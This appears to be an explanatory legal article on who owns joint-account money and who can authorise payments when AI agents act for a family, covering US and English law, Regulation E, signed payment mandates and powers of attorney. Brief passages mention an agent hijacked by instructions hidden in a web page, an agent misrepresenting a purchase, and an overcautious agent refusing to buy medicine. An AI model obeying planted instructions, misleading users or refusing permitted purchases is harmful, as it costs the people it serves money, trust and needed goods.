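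A bank may also reverse a transfer out of a joint account. The Royal Bank of Scotland froze a couple's joint account after the wife reported a marital dispute, and returned £24,182 that the husband had already moved to his own account, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4633076*. He complained, saying that his lawyer had told her about the transfer in advance and she hadn't objected.

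A freeze can also last for years. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4730583*, Santander had treated an account as disputed since 2020 and would release nothing without both owners' authority. By the time Mr S complained to the ombudsman, he had lost contact with the other owner and was paying storage costs himself. A less drastic option is to switch the account from one signature to two, though this helps only if the owners still speak to each other. In *CS21 000274*, a decision by the Channel Islands ombudsman (CIFO), a bank accepted that this switch would have been appropriate if it had known about a dispute.

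### How much of the money is Dana's

Under the UPC, a joint account belongs to the living owners in proportion to their net contributions, unless there is clear and convincing evidence that they intended something else. The Maine Legislature's *§6-211. Ownership during lifetime* defines the term in a long sentence that amounts to this:

net contribution = deposits made by or for the owner − payments made to or for that owner − a share of any charges + a share of any interest

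A payment doesn't count against an owner if the money went to another owner's use. If Dana withdraws $300 and buys Ruth's medicine, the payment reduces Ruth's net contribution, not Dana's. If Dana spends the $300 on concert tickets for herself, her own net contribution falls from $6,000 to $5,700. If the account earns $600 in interest, $540 is Ruth's. The family would have to divide the cost of groceries that Dana and Ruth both eat.

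When Dana orders the transfer, nobody has withdrawn anything, so her net contribution is the $6,000 she paid in. The bank may send her $20,000, but $14,000 of it is open to challenge.

The UPC doesn't determine what happens when one owner withdraws too much. Its official comment leaves such cases to "general law", although Weisbord and Sterk point out that this is one of the most common disputes between living owners. The other owner usually sues for conversion, a civil claim against someone who has treated another person's property as their own.

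California has filled the gap by giving the other owners a share of any "excess withdrawal", according to Public.Law's *Probate Code section 5301*. FindLaw's *California Code, Probate Code* defines this as the part of a withdrawal that exceeds what the person had contributed just before making it. Here it is $20,000 minus $6,000, or $14,000. The other owners share the excess in proportion to their contributions to what is left in the account. All of the remaining $40,000 is Ruth's, so the whole $14,000 is also hers, bringing her back to the $54,000 she paid in. A conservator or an agent acting for a living owner can also make the claim, so Mark might be able to do so for his mother.

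In *Lee v. Yang*, a 2003 California case, a man sued his former fiancée for withdrawing more than $300,000 from their joint accounts. He lost because the court treated a withdrawal above a person's own contributions as a gift unless the person who withdrew the money had a separate legal duty to account for it. In response, California's legislature explicitly extended the net-contribution rule to money that has left the account.

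#### Proving a gift, or a contribution

Dana could keep the $14,000 if Ruth had meant to give it to her. "Clear and convincing" is a higher standard than the ordinary civil test of more likely than not. In a 1983 Idaho case, a grandson who had withdrawn money from his grandmother's account couldn't meet it. But people do make such gifts. In *Shourek v. Stirling* (1993), an Indiana widow had added her late husband's niece to her accounts, and the niece withdrew money four hours before the widow died. The widow's estate sued. Bank staff had explained the account types to the widow, and she had chosen one that let either of them withdraw without restriction. She had also given the niece keys to her home and told her where to find the passbooks. The state's supreme court sent the case back for a trial on what the widow had intended.

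In *McDaniels v. Rutter* (2021), a Pennsylvania man added his girlfriend to his bank account, and they later broke up. Nine years after that, he deposited a $700,000 inheritance in the account and then moved it to one of his own. She demanded half, arguing that the deposit had been a gift to her. The account agreement described the money as jointly owned but didn't mention gifts during the owners' lifetimes. The court applied the net-contribution rule, so he kept all $700,000.

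Ruth's case is easy because the sums are simple. After ten years of pension deposits, pharmacy bills and shared groceries, it could take a forensic accountant to work out each woman's net contribution. Weisbord and Sterk found few lawsuits between people who had both paid into an account, and suspect that the cost of this accounting deters many more. According to the original 1969 comment to the UPC, courts would divide an account equally when nobody could prove who had paid in what, but the 1989 revision dropped that guidance, so there is now no set answer for a mother and daughter without records.

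An AI agent could keep a running tally of deposits and withdrawals from the bank feed. The feed shows that $180 went to a supermarket, but it doesn't show who ate the food. Someone would have to tell the agent that, and on Dana's login it would usually be Dana. Ruth would need her own copy of the tally to correct it.

#### Married owners

If Ruth and Dana were married, the UPC would presume that each had contributed half unless one of them proved otherwise. Some states add other protections. In Florida, for instance, a married couple's joint account is normally a "tenancy by the entirety", which prevents creditors from taking the money for one spouse's separate debts.

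In community property states such as California and Texas, spouses generally own equally what either of them earns during the marriage. A wife whose salary supplies every dollar in an account may therefore own only half of it. An AI agent that assigned ownership by whose paycheck funded each deposit would get this wrong.

### States that divide the money differently

A minority of states start from equal ownership. They borrow the idea of joint tenancy from land law, and treat a deposit into a joint account as a gift of half to the other owner. Some courts go further and let either owner withdraw everything and keep it. The state can therefore change the answer completely:

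| Rule | Dana's share of the $60,000 | Part of the $20,000 that Ruth could challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Net contribution (Maine, California and most other states) | $6,000 | $14,000 |
| Equal shares (New York and Arkansas, for example) | $30,000 | None |
| Either owner may take it all (Wisconsin, for example) | Whatever she withdraws | None |

Courts have ruled differently when a daughter withdrew money from an account she shared with a parent. In *Robbins v. Lemay* (2021), an Arkansas father sued the daughter who had emptied their joint account. An appeals court revived his claim after a lower court had dismissed it, because an owner who takes more than half is liable for the excess. In *Mack v. Mack* (2015), a Delaware mother had put money into an account she had shared with her daughter for 25 years. The daughter withdrew it, and the court refused to make her return it. The court emphasized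 that both women had signed cards that let either of them withdraw money and placed no limit on how they used it.

None of these starting points is a good guess at what families want. Weisbord and Sterk argue that nobody opens a joint account expecting a court to add up the deposits or intending to give away exactly half. Outside marriage, most people who open one want the other holder to help with their banking or to inherit what is left. New York, which has followed the equal-shares approach longer than any other state, is considering a change to net contribution.

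### Access without ownership

Many older people add a relative to an account just so the relative can pay the bills. Lawyers call this a convenience account. The relative can withdraw money, but only for the depositor's benefit, and owns none of it. Even in states that presume joint account holders own equal shares, courts often set that presumption aside when they find that the depositor intended a convenience account.

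Courts look at how people behaved to decide who owns the money. In a New York case, a father kept the only passbook and received all the brokerage statements, and a court declared him sole owner of the accounts he shared with his son. In a Mississippi case, a woman who had withdrawn $300,000 from joint accounts had repeatedly referred to them as the other woman's. In *Estate of Haynes v. Gaines* (2023), an elderly Ohio couple had added a woman to their account solely to help with their finances and medical bills. The court held her liable for more than $83,000 in wrongful withdrawals.

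The UPC lets a depositor explicitly name someone who can use the account but has no right to the money in it, and choose whether that person's access continues if the depositor becomes incapacitated. Banks don't always offer this option. Chase offers convenience accounts only to customers who already have them, while Bank of America suggests that older customers add a trusted relative as a co-owner. Weisbord and Sterk think most unmarried people would do better with a power of attorney for help during life and a payable-on-death account, which passes to a named person when the owner dies and gives that person no access before then.

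A court might not see Ruth's account as a convenience account, because Dana put in $6,000 of her own and lives in the house that the account helps to run. If Dana had contributed nothing and only paid Ruth's bills, Ruth would have a strong claim to the entire $20,000, even in New York.

### England and Wales

English courts start closer to the net-contribution rule, though their reasoning is different. When one person puts money into joint names, a court presumes a "resulting trust", meaning that the account holders hold the money for whoever provided it. Anyone who claims the money was a gift has to prove it.

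The Law Gazette describes *Re Northall* (2010), in which Mrs Northall sold her house and received a check for £54,836 but had no bank account. One of her six sons, Christopher, opened a joint account for the two of them and paid out £28,625 in less than three weeks. Mrs Northall died in January 2007, and the next day he moved the rest to an account he held with his wife. Christopher argued that his mother had told him to make the withdrawals and had wanted him to have whatever was left.

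The judge ordered the son to account for the remaining balance and for every earlier withdrawal that he could not show his mother had requested. The account form provided for the survivor to inherit, but there was no evidence that anyone had pointed this out to her. In an earlier case, *Aroso v Coutts*, the bank had pointed out very clear terms to the customer, and his nephew kept the money.

Adding a name to an account can therefore leave ownership of the money unchanged. In *Drakeford v Cotton* (2012), a widow had her daughter's name added to two accounts containing about £52,000, and everyone later accepted that the daughter had at first acquired no share of the money, according to Law Journals. The ombudsman's decision about Mrs B is compatible with this because it concerned what Santander could pay out. Her sons could still take the ex-partner to court over the £20,000.

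### If Ruth dies first

Most joint accounts also determine who inherits the money in them. Under the UPC, the balance when one owner dies normally belongs to the surviving owners, and a will doesn't change that. If Ruth died with the $60,000 untouched, Dana would get all of it, even if Ruth's will divided everything equally between her children. State law and the account's terms can change this rule. At Chase, joint accounts in Louisiana have no right of survivorship, and those in Texas have one only if the owners clearly choose it.

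Taking the money early could leave Dana worse off. Courts disagree about whether an estate can reclaim money that a joint owner withdrew beyond their share before the other owner died, but most allow it. In a 2014 Georgia case, a niece, effectively the full-time caregiver for an elderly couple, had moved money from their joint accounts into her own. She would have inherited it if she had waited, but the court made her repay the estate. A Minnesota court in 2012 let a daughter keep what she had withdrawn during her father's life. She had cared for him without pay, and nothing suggested that he wanted the money to go to anyone else.

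These rules also give both Mark and Dana a financial interest in where Ruth keeps her money. If Mark persuades Ruth to move her savings into an account in her name alone, the money may pass under her will instead of going to Dana. He may sincerely want to protect his mother, but an AI agent shouldn't assume that the one urging caution is neutral.

### Should an AI agent do whatever the bank would allow?

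A simple default for an AI agent would be to carry out any transfer that the bank would accept from the person asking. The great advantage of this rule is certainty, because the agent can look up who is allowed to withdraw. Ownership depends on state law, years of deposits and what Ruth intended when she opened the account. Courts find ownership hard to establish even after a trial, and an AI model working from a bank feed and some chat messages would often get it wrong.

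The default also gives both owners equal access. Dana can pay for an ambulance or repairs to a burst pipe as easily as Ruth could, without first showing that the money is hers. Under a strict ownership rule, she would have to justify ordinary household spending once she had used up her $6,000, and an overcautious AI agent might refuse to buy her mother's medicine. Dana could already make the same transfer in the bank's app, so the default gives her no new power.

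But banks have this freedom largely because they know so little about their customers' arrangements. The AI agent may know much more. It can see Ruth's pension arriving every month, and her instruction to leave the money alone may be a few lines above Dana's request. The statutes that excuse a bank from acting on such information protect financial institutions. They say nothing about protecting the company that provides an AI agent, and they expressly leave Ruth's claim against Dana intact. (Whether Dana's approval is valid authorization for the payment itself is a separate question of payments law.)

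Ruth and Dana may both withdraw from the account, but only Dana has a login. Ruth would have to go to the bank to withdraw money, and by then it might be gone. The ombudsman in Mrs B's case recognized that it is harder to dispute money after someone has withdrawn it. A lawsuit over $14,000 could cost Ruth much of what she stood to recover, and she would be suing the daughter she lives with.

A withdrawal can be a crime even if the bank allows it. Weisbord and Sterk found that courts usually uphold theft convictions when someone takes money from a joint account that another person funded, even if the defendant argues that the bank let either owner withdraw. In 1999, however, Montana's supreme court upheld the dismissal of a theft case against a woman who had moved $26,000 out of an account she shared with a friend in his eighties, although she may have breached a duty of loyalty to him. Dana's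 own contributions would make a prosecution unlikely, but the bank's permission alone wouldn't make a withdrawal lawful.

The default also doesn't give the family a clear answer when they disagree. Once Ruth objects, Chase may or may not block the account, so an AI agent can't know in advance what the bank would allow.

The bank's withdrawal rules are therefore a sensible limit on what an AI agent can do, and a good default for groceries, utilities and other household spending. The agent should not rely on them for a large transfer to one owner's private account when it knows that another owner objects. It should instead leave the disputed money where it is and ask both women, while paying the bills as usual. This is less restrictive than a bank's block and much easier to undo than a completed transfer. In a net-contribution state, the disputed part is $14,000. A family can also agree on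 stricter limits in advance.

It is also easy to get around, because Dana can open the bank's app and send the $20,000 herself. To stop that, Ruth would have to write to the bank or move her share into her own account. In most states her share would be $54,000, but in New York, Dana might have a claim against Ruth if Ruth took more than $30,000.

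## What counts as authorisation when an AI agent makes a payment

Ruth is finding the stairs difficult. She asks Dana to find out what a stairlift costs, but not to buy one until she has thought about it. Dana tells the AI agent to buy a good stairlift for under $5,000. It finds one for $4,500, Dana approves the purchase on her phone, and the agent pays with her debit card for the joint account.

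| Step | Record | Whose consent it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth talks to Dana | None | Nobody's |
| Dana types her request | A message in Dana's ChatGPT account | Dana's, to a stairlift under $5,000 |
| The AI agent fills a cart | The shop's order, with model and price | Nobody's yet |
| Dana approves with her fingerprint | The item, the total and the card | Dana's, to this purchase |
| The bank approves the charge | A valid card and enough money | Dana's, through her card |
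| The bank pays the shop's bank | A $4,500 debit on the statement | Nobody's |

In the fifth step, which payments companies call "authorization", the bank only agrees to pay. It checks the card, the balance and signs of fraud, but not whether the family agreed. The money moves in the last step, settlement. Dana gave every consent in the table, although in most states the $4,500 would probably count against Ruth's share of the account, because the stairlift is for her.

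### Authority in agency law

In agency law, a person has actual authority to do what the principal has allowed, whether expressly or by implication. *The Next AI Frontier*, by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives an instruction to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each as an example of express authority. A standing request for the regular Sunday groceries also carries implied authority to use some discretion.

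Apparent authority, which protects outsiders, exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, usually because of something the principal said or did. In an example from Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a bar manager orders supplies from a distributor who believes she can commit the bar to new contracts. Similarly, if Ruth has let Dana charge things to Ruth's hardware store account for years and then privately tells her to stop, Ruth may still have to pay the next bill, because the store had no way of knowing about the instruction.

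Dana had Ruth's actual authority to research stairlifts, but not to buy one. As a co-owner of the account, Dana also had her own right to use it, so neither the bank nor the shop had any reason to object.

AI agents don't fit this framework well. Dalton Powell explains that under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US agency law, principals and agents must be persons, and a program is only an instrument of the person using it. On this view, Dana used a tool to buy the stairlift, much as she could have used a web browser. If the tool orders the wrong model, she may have a complaint about a faulty product, but she had no legal agent who could exceed their authority. As of October 2025, courts had yet to apply agency law to autonomous AI systems, according to lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine.

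A company can be a legal agent even though its software can't. Consumer Reports' *Engineering "Loyalty By Design" In Agentic Systems* proposes services in which the company running the AI agent agrees to act for the customer. But most providers have little reason to take on a legal agent's duties voluntarily.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted in most US states but not New York, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that initiates actions or responds to electronic records without a person reviewing them. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks. Dana's AI agent and a shop's sales software could therefore agree on a binding sale while Dana was asleep.

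Despite the name, the act doesn't turn software into a legal agent with duties. It helps a shop show that it has a contract with Dana, but doesn't establish that Ruth agreed to anything. It is also unclear whether a company that must give a consumer information can send it to the consumer's AI agent instead. At a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium, some participants thought software might read dense disclosures better than people do, while others worried about consumers who never saw them.

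### When a relative exceeds their permission

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect US consumers against unauthorized electronic transfers from their bank accounts, including debit card payments. A consumer who reports an unauthorized transfer within two days of discovering it loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for a report within 60 days, and there is no limit after that. If the bank thinks the consumer authorized the transfer, it has to prove it.

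The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", meaning a card, a code or another means of access. If a family member has permission to make transfers and goes beyond it, the consumer is "fully liable" until they tell the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

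Suppose Ruth also has a bank account of her own, and lets Dana save its debit card in the AI agent to pay for prescriptions. Someone then uses the card to buy a $900 phone. The likely result for Ruth depends on who it was and how they got access:

| Who bought the phone | Likely result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| Dana, who had the card for prescriptions | Ruth bears the full $900 |
| Dana, after Ruth told the bank to stop accepting her payments | Unauthorized, so the bank bears most or all of it |
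| A cousin who got into Dana's phone without permission | Probably unauthorized, since Ruth never gave the cousin access |
| Dana, who got the card from Ruth by fraud | Unauthorized |

The first and last cases can be hard to tell apart because the payment would look the same in both. If Dana meant to buy only prescriptions and later decided to buy the phone, she exceeded her authority. If she was already planning to buy the phone when she asked for the card, Ruth could argue that Dana obtained the card by fraud.

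Ruth also has to notify the bank to end her liability to it. Telling Dana to stop, or typing "no more purchases" into the AI agent, isn't enough. She would be wise to remove the card from the agent as well.

The benefit requirement can also defeat a claim. *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) identifies it as an obstacle for consumers who dispute an AI agent's purchases. If Dana had bought the stairlift with Ruth's card, Ruth would struggle to argue that she hadn't benefited. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case about a man who received $25 a month for letting someone else be a secondary user of his credit card account. Because he had benefited, he couldn't claim that the card's use was unauthorized.

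Regulation E helps Ruth even less with the joint account. Because Dana is an owner, the bank would very probably treat even a $20,000 transfer to her as authorized. Ruth would then have only her claim against Dana.

### Where lawyers disagree

The rule about relatives is well established, but lawyers disagree about whether it also covers an AI agent that ignores its user's instructions. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by Goodwin, another US law firm, calls disputes between users and their banks "largely settled". In its view, someone who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the payments that follow unless they had told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. But *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by Klungness, Arruda Rosenthal and colleagues, calls it "currently unresolved" whether giving an AI agent access to an account satisfies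 Regulation E's authorization requirements. The Consumer Bankers Association leaves open whether giving an agent access counts as handing over an access device, and Lande warns that banks may have to pay for AI agents' mistakes.

Goodwin is probably right that the user bears the loss when they knowingly connect a card and the AI agent buys the wrong thing. If the software is a tool, the user made the payment. If the company running it counts as a separate person, the user gave that company access.

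It is harder to decide whether a payment was authorised when the AI agent has been hijacked. Suppose a thief hides instructions in a web page, and the agent follows them and sends the thief money. The user never meant to give the thief access, and Regulation E protects consumers when someone obtains an access device, such as a card or password, through fraud. But the thief may only have influenced software that already had permission to pay. According to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026), Representative Bill Foster questioned in June 2026 whether there was enough legal certainty about payments that go wrong because of an AI agent.

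The payment method also affects who bears a loss:

- **Credit cards:** Regulation Z usually limits a consumer's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but the limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had apparent authority. That arguably makes it easier to treat an AI agent's purchase as authorized. On the other hand, consumers can dispute goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. Goodwin points out that the merchant usually bears the loss in these disputes.
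- **Wire transfers:** Under state commercial law, a customer and a bank can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound even by a transfer they didn't authorize.

For everyday purchases by an AI agent, a credit card is usually safer than a debit card, and a wire transfer is the riskiest choice. The major card networks also go further than the law requires by promising that cardholders won't have to pay for unauthorized transactions, but whether that promise applies still depends on what counts as unauthorized.

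Disputes between users and AI providers are less settled than disputes with banks. Goodwin describes an AI agent that books a flight that matches every stated preference but leaves only an hour to clear customs, recheck bags and make a connection. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition. A court would have to consider what the user said, what the agent understood and what records existed. For smaller losses, a lawsuit may cost more than it recovers, and many online services require arbitration. Ruth isn't the provider's customer, so she may also have no contract on which to base a claim.

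### Signed payment mandates

Better records could resolve some of these disputes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for proving what a user allowed an AI agent to buy. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body that plans to develop it further, so the details may change.

AP2 uses two digitally signed records called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and a Payment Mandate covers how much to pay, to whom and with which card. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how they work when the user is present. If Dana's AI agent used the protocol, buying the stairlift would go roughly like this:

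1. The shop signs the finished order, so that any later change is detectable.
2. A trusted screen shows Dana the order and the payment. Ordinary software has to control this screen, because an AI model could misrepresent what she is approving.
3. Dana approves, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software creates the two signed mandates.
4. The company providing her payment credentials checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token for this purchase.
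5. The shop checks that the Checkout Mandate matches its order, and its payment processor checks that the token is for that order.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

A hash, which is a short code calculated from the order, links the two mandates. If someone swapped the stairlift for a more expensive model, the codes would no longer match.

The user can also approve limits in advance and let the AI agent shop alone. The user's mandate is then "open", and the agent signs a "closed" mandate for each purchase. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the limits can cover the shops, items, cards, dates, payment amounts, payment frequency and total budget. Dana could allow one payment a month of up to $80 to Ruth's pharmacy, with a total budget of $700. A malicious web page might still trick the agent into buying the wrong medicine, but the companies checking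 the mandate should reject an attempt to buy a $900 phone.

The signature on a mandate may not be the user's own. In one version of the system, an outside issuer gives the user a digital credential for signing mandates. In the other, which AP2's *Agent Authorization* calls the Trusted Agent Provider approach, the AI agent's provider signs after the user approves. The shop then has to trust the provider's claim that Dana agreed.

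AP2 can supply evidence for a dispute, but its rules don't determine who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the records. Klungness and colleagues also note that courts have not yet tested this kind of evidence.

### A valid token and a narrower instruction

Signed records are most useful when a user's latest instruction is narrower than the access they have already granted. In the Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who asks an AI agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using an access token (a digital pass that lets an app use an account without the password) that it received when the user connected their shopping account weeks earlier. The shop sees a valid token that still permits purchases, but only the AI provider has a record of the instruction not to buy.

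Luitel proposes five remedies:

- A signed record should connect the user's account, the AI agent and this particular task.
- The provider should turn the request into specific limits, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and the user should approve them before the agent starts.
- A temporary reference number should accompany the task through every company's records.
- The company carrying out each action should first check it against the limits. The shop would make this check at checkout.
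- Every company should keep records in which later changes are detectable.

AP2 already does some of this. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on July 21, 2026, would generally require real-time records of what certain AI agents do for users. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. But Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

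Ruth's instruction about the stairlift was much like the one about the shirt. If Dana had passed it on accurately, Luitel's system would have blocked the purchase. But Dana told the AI agent to buy. The system starts with the user's account, which Ruth's instruction never reached, so it would produce excellent evidence that the purchase was authorized.

### Adding a co-owner's consent

AP2 has the same gap. Its glossary defines the user as "the human initiating the task and providing financial authority", but in Ruth's family one person can initiate the task and another can provide the financial authority. A mandate can prove that the user of record approved a payment, but none of the limits listed in AP2's documentation requires a second person's approval.

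Developers could add a limit that requires two signatures, because AP2 lets them define new types of limit. A family could then require the AI agent to obtain both Dana's and Ruth's signatures before making any payment above $1,000. Ruth would need her own way to sign, on a device that Dana doesn't control.

A rule requiring Ruth's signature would protect her only if the bank or wallet company applied it to the account itself and rejected any mandate she hadn't signed. AP2 has the AI agent draft each mandate for the user to approve, so Dana could otherwise approve one that didn't mention Ruth. Chase doesn't promise to enforce two signatures even for ordinary withdrawals, but a bank that did could stop an unwanted purchase before the money moved, without having to work out whose money it was.

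### To whom would a loyal AI agent be loyal?

Some researchers want the law to make AI providers loyal to the people they serve. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have thought hard about making software do what its principal wants, but much less about loyalty and the other people affected. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, propose that Congress impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents, starting with sectors such as finance and healthcare. They doubt that courts would create this duty from existing agency law, which requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. The software itself couldn't owe the duty, since it has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages.

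Their proposal would require companies to disclose commercial relationships that might influence an AI agent's choices, and would bar them from steering users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially harmed the users' interests. Companies would need informed consent to use data for anything beyond the user's instructions, and explicit consent before some high-stakes actions. These rules would help both women if a provider earned a commission on the most expensive stairlift.

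But Genasci Smith and colleagues mean loyalty to the user, who in this family is Dana. When Dana and Ruth disagree, a provider that followed these rules would take Dana's side. It would ask for Dana's consent to a $20,000 transfer out of the joint account, and she would give it. The data rule might also stop the provider from warning Ruth, because Dana hadn't asked it to.

Congress could instead extend the duty to every owner of a connected account. The provider would then have to identify the owners, contact Ruth, and serve two principals with opposing interests. Agency law generally requires an agent with divided loyalties to disclose them and get the principal's informed consent, so Dana would have to accept an AI agent that also worked for her mother. Many users would refuse and might choose a provider that asked fewer questions.

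A more modest option is to keep the provider's duty of loyalty to the user but limit what it can justify. A lawyer owes a client loyalty but may not help the client commit fraud. Similarly, a provider could owe Dana loyalty but have a duty not to help her take money it has good reason to believe is Ruth's. That might stop the $20,000 transfer if Ruth's objection was in the chat. It wouldn't have stopped the stairlift purchase, because Ruth spoke only to Dana.

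## Powers of attorney and other proxies

Mark has no login to the AI agent and no share of the joint account, but he has a signed document that lets him act for Ruth. How far the agent should follow him depends on the document's terms and her state's law. In most states, that law is based on the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL). When Michigan was considering the act in October 2023, 30 other states already had a similar process, according to the Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act; Create* (2023). Other states, such as California, have their own rules. A bill introduced in 2026 proposed to rewrite California's statute and form, according to CalMatters' *AB 2199* (2026).

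### Signing the document and putting it into effect

To create a power of attorney, Ruth signs it, or tells someone else to sign her name while she is close enough to see or hear it. The act doesn't require a notary, but Ruth would be unwise to skip one, because the law presumes that a notarized signature is genuine and the rules that make banks accept a power of attorney apply only to notarized ones. Some states require more. The bill that Michigan's House passed required a notary or two witnesses for a power of attorney to remain in effect after the giver lost capacity. Utah has let people sign and notarize the document electronically since May 6, 2026, according to the National Law Review. Even a notarized document can fail if someone proves forgery, fraud or undue influence.

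The power starts as soon as Ruth signs, unless she chooses a later date or event. So when Mark presents the document, an AI agent can't infer that Ruth has lost the ability to decide, because she may only have wanted help with the bills.

People who don't want to hand over power early can write a "springing" power of attorney, which usually starts when the giver loses capacity. Someone named in the document, or failing that a physician or psychologist, must confirm the loss in writing. In a 2002 survey by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), 23% of lawyers said their clients preferred springing powers, and 61% said their clients preferred immediate ones. NCCUSL's comments favor immediate powers because anyone the giver would trust later should be trustworthy enough now. *Financial Powers of Attorney*, by Odom, McDonald and Underwood, reports critics' reply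 that a proxy can't abuse a power that hasn't started. Some people compromise by signing an immediate power and leaving it with their lawyer until the family needs it.

Under the act, a power of attorney is durable, meaning that it survives the giver's loss of capacity, unless the document provides otherwise. The model law that the act replaced had the opposite default. In 2016, Odom and colleagues noted that most states outside the act still had that opposite default, and that Delaware had adopted most of the act but not this part. If Mark's document doesn't mention durability, an AI agent therefore has to find out which state's law governs it. That is the state named in the document or, if none is named, the state where Ruth signed.

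### The proxy's duties

Mark accepts the role by starting to act for Ruth. From then on he has three duties that she can't waive. He must do what he knows she reasonably expects or, if he doesn't know, what is in her best interest. He must act in good faith, and he must stay within the authority she gave him.

Mark has further duties unless the document changes them. He must be loyal, avoid conflicts of interest that would impair his judgment, take ordinary care and record every transaction. He must also cooperate with whoever makes Ruth's health care decisions, and try to preserve her estate plan if he knows what it is and it still suits her interests.

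Ruth's expectations come before her best interest when the two conflict. If she has given $50 a month to her church for decades, stopping would save her money, but a proxy who knows she wants to continue shouldn't cancel the donation. An AI agent that Mark had told to "cut unnecessary spending" could easily make the mistake of canceling it.

The duty of loyalty is looser than the traditional one, which required an agent to act only for the principal's benefit. NCCUSL relaxed it because most proxies are relatives who already have conflicts of interest, such as shared property or an expected inheritance. Mark isn't liable merely because a careful decision in Ruth's interest also helps him. He can pay for repairs to her roof even if he will inherit the house. Ruth can also sign a clause that excuses him from liability, except for dishonesty, an improper motive or reckless indifference to her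 interests.

### General and express powers

The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) includes an optional form on which Ruth can initial any of 13 subjects, such as real estate, taxes and banking, or all of them at once. Each subject covers many powers. General authority over banking, for example, lets a proxy open and close accounts, withdraw money by electronic transfer, and apply for debit cards.

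Even a document that lets Mark do everything Ruth could do leaves some powers out. He may do the following only if the document expressly allows it:

- make a gift
- create, change or end a living trust
- create or change survivorship rights or beneficiary designations
- pass his authority to someone else
- give up certain of Ruth's rights, such as survivor benefits from a pension

Ruth has to initial each of these powers on the form, below a warning that they could significantly reduce her property or change who inherits it.

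Courts don't always interpret powers of attorney the same way. In a 2015 Kentucky case that Odom and colleagues describe, a wife held a power of attorney that let her transfer her husband's property to a trust. While he was incapacitated, she created a trust and made herself a trustee. An appeals court ruled that permission to put property into a trust didn't include permission to create one. In Tennessee, by contrast, a proxy needs express authority to change the beneficiary of a life insurance policy, but a general power to "transact all insurance business" counts as express authority. An AI agent that searched a power of attorney for the word "trust" or "insurance" would get the wrong answer in one of the two states.

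The rule on survivorship would matter if Mark moved Ruth's $54,000 from the joint account into an account in her name alone to keep it away from Dana. He would have spent none of it, but Dana would no longer inherit it as the surviving owner. Whether a plain withdrawal changes survivorship rights is arguable, but Mark's duty to preserve the estate plan applies either way. In *Liberty Bank of Arkansas v. Byrd* (2016), a husband used his incapacitated wife's power of attorney to move their jointly owned property into his own trust. She had intended her assets to benefit her child from an earlier marriage, and the court ordered the property held for her side of the family.

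### Ruth can overrule Mark

Ruth keeps all of her own authority when she gives Mark a power of attorney. While she has capacity, she can still spend her money, close her accounts, and tell Mark to stop. She can also reject one of his decisions without canceling the document. Mark has to follow any of her expectations that he knows about, so once she has told him not to sell her car, he has no authority to sell it, even if he thinks selling would be wiser.

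A proxy who ignores an explicit refusal may leave the family with a lawsuit. In *Harris v. Peterson* (2012), a Georgia man had authorized his sister-in-law to sell real estate for him. She allegedly gave him a deed transferring his share of an inherited property to her husband, and he refused to sign it. She then signed it herself, using his power of attorney. The trial court ruled for her without a trial, but the appeals court reversed because there was at least a genuine dispute about whether she could act against his wishes. Georgia had not yet adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, whose duty to follow known expectations would make her position much harder to defend.

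OpenAI's rule that the later of two equally ranked instructions wins is therefore wrong for Ruth and Mark. If Mark tells an AI agent to cancel Ruth's newspaper and Ruth tells it not to, the agent should keep the newspaper no matter who spoke last, unless Ruth has since changed her mind. Ruth doesn't have the same priority over Dana, who co-owns the account and isn't her proxy.

If Ruth loses capacity, which the law tests separately for each decision, a durable power of attorney lets Mark keep acting for her. He gains no new powers when that happens. Her earlier wishes still bind him as far as he knows them, so an instruction she gave the AI agent last year could still be good evidence of what he ought to do.

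### When a bank must accept the document

Banks have often been reluctant to deal with proxies. In the 2002 survey, 63% of the lawyers had occasional difficulty getting others to accept a power of attorney, and 17% had frequent difficulty. A refusal can leave a family stuck, because a person who has lost capacity can't sign a replacement.

After Mark presents a notarized power of attorney, the act gives the bank seven business days to accept it or to request his sworn certification of the facts, a lawyer's opinion on a legal question or an English translation. Once the bank has what it requested, it has five more business days to accept. It can't insist on its own form. If it refuses without a good reason, a court can order it to accept and to pay the legal costs of the case, though states can choose to apply these penalties only to the official form. Odom and colleagues point out that most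 refusals never reach court, so families may be unable to recover what they spend arguing with the bank.

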